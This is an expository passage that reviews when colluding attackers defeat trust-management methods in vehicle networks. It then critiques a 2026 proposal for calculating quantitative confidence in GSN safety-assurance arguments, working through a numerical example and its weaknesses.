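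Abasıkeleş-Turgut also raised the share of attackers until the methods failed. The system still worked with 40 per cent attackers if they lied only in their reports, but every method broke down at about one third if they also colluded on feedback. One likely reason is that the credibility check relies on the majority of witnesses, and attackers can be a local majority well before they are half of all vehicles. If a third of vehicles are attackers and five witnesses are chosen at random, most of the witnesses will be attackers about 21 per cent of the time.

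### Confidence in a safety argument

A safety argument breaks the claim "the system is safe" into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Engineers often draw it as a graph in the Goal Structuring Notation, which shows what supports what but not how confident anyone should be in the result. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate that confidence. The method is compositional because it derives confidence in the whole argument from opinions about its parts and the links between them.

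Every claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion about whether it holds. The initial opinions come from test counts or expert judgement, and the way the parts support a claim determines the operator:

- If independent sources support the same claim, cumulative fusion adds their evidence.
- If a claim needs all its sub-claims to hold, multiplication combines them, like a logical "and".
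- If any one of the sub-claims is enough, co-multiplication combines them, like a logical "or".
- Each step from support to conclusion also has two opinions of its own, one about the conclusion if the support holds and one if it doesn't.

In a worked example, the system is safe only if it deals with two hazards. One test result supports the claim about the first hazard, with the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), and a second line of support for that claim has no evidence yet. The second hazard has two alternative safeguards, whose evidence has the opinions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The conclusion of each step in the argument gets the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its support holds and full disbelief if it doesn't. The resulting opinion that the system is safe is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21).

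The calculation can show which evidence matters most. With base rates of 0.5, removing the evidence for the weaker safeguard lowers the belief in safety to roughly 0.7, because the other safeguard remains. Removing the test result for the first hazard lowers it to roughly 0.3. A plain average of the three evidence beliefs would not show this difference.

It is much less clear whether anyone should rely on the 0.74 itself. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed earlier proposals for quantifying confidence and found cases in which the calculation gives an implausible answer. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Herd and colleagues offer a worked example but don't compare its result with how any real system performed, so they don't answer this objection.

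Implausible answers are also easy to find under the new rules. The second line of support for the first hazard has no evidence, and cumulative fusion ignores it. An argument that is meant to have two independent lines of support but has evidence for only one therefore gets the same confidence as an argument designed with one. Averaging fusion would lower the belief at that point from 0.86 to 0.75. The layout of the graph also affects the result. Even with perfect evidence, the example reaches a belief of only 0.86, because each step loses a little. Adding one more intermediate claim at the top to make the argument easier to read lowers the belief to about 0.82.

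Counting evidence can also be wrong for claims of this kind. Suppose a team runs 99 tests of a safeguard and the hazard occurs in one. With W = 2, the belief that the safeguard works is 0.97. That may be a fair estimate of how often it works, but one genuine failure refutes the claim that the hazard can't occur.

The values of W and the base rates need checking too. An opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) corresponds to 18 successful tests at W = 2, but at W = 10 the same tests give a belief of only 0.64. Base rates also affect belief, because multiplication turns part of the uncommitted mass into belief. In the example, the belief that the claims about the two hazards both hold is 0.72 with base rates of 0.1 and 0.81 with base rates of 0.9.

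Herd and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of evidence are often not independent, for instance when several measures come from the same dataset. They varied their confidence in one assumption to see how the result changed, but the case they label "full uncertainty" has d = 1, which is full disbelief. It therefore shows the result when the assumption is false, rather than when nobody knows whether it is true.

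A stronger test would use arguments for systems whose later safety record is known. Researchers could remove evidence, copy a report under a new name or insert a test result they know to be false, and check whether the confidence changes as it should. They should also check whether the calculated confidence predicts later failures better than the plain average. In the worked example, the calculated confidence is 0.74 and the plain average is 0.77, so close that a single plausible result can't show which method is better.
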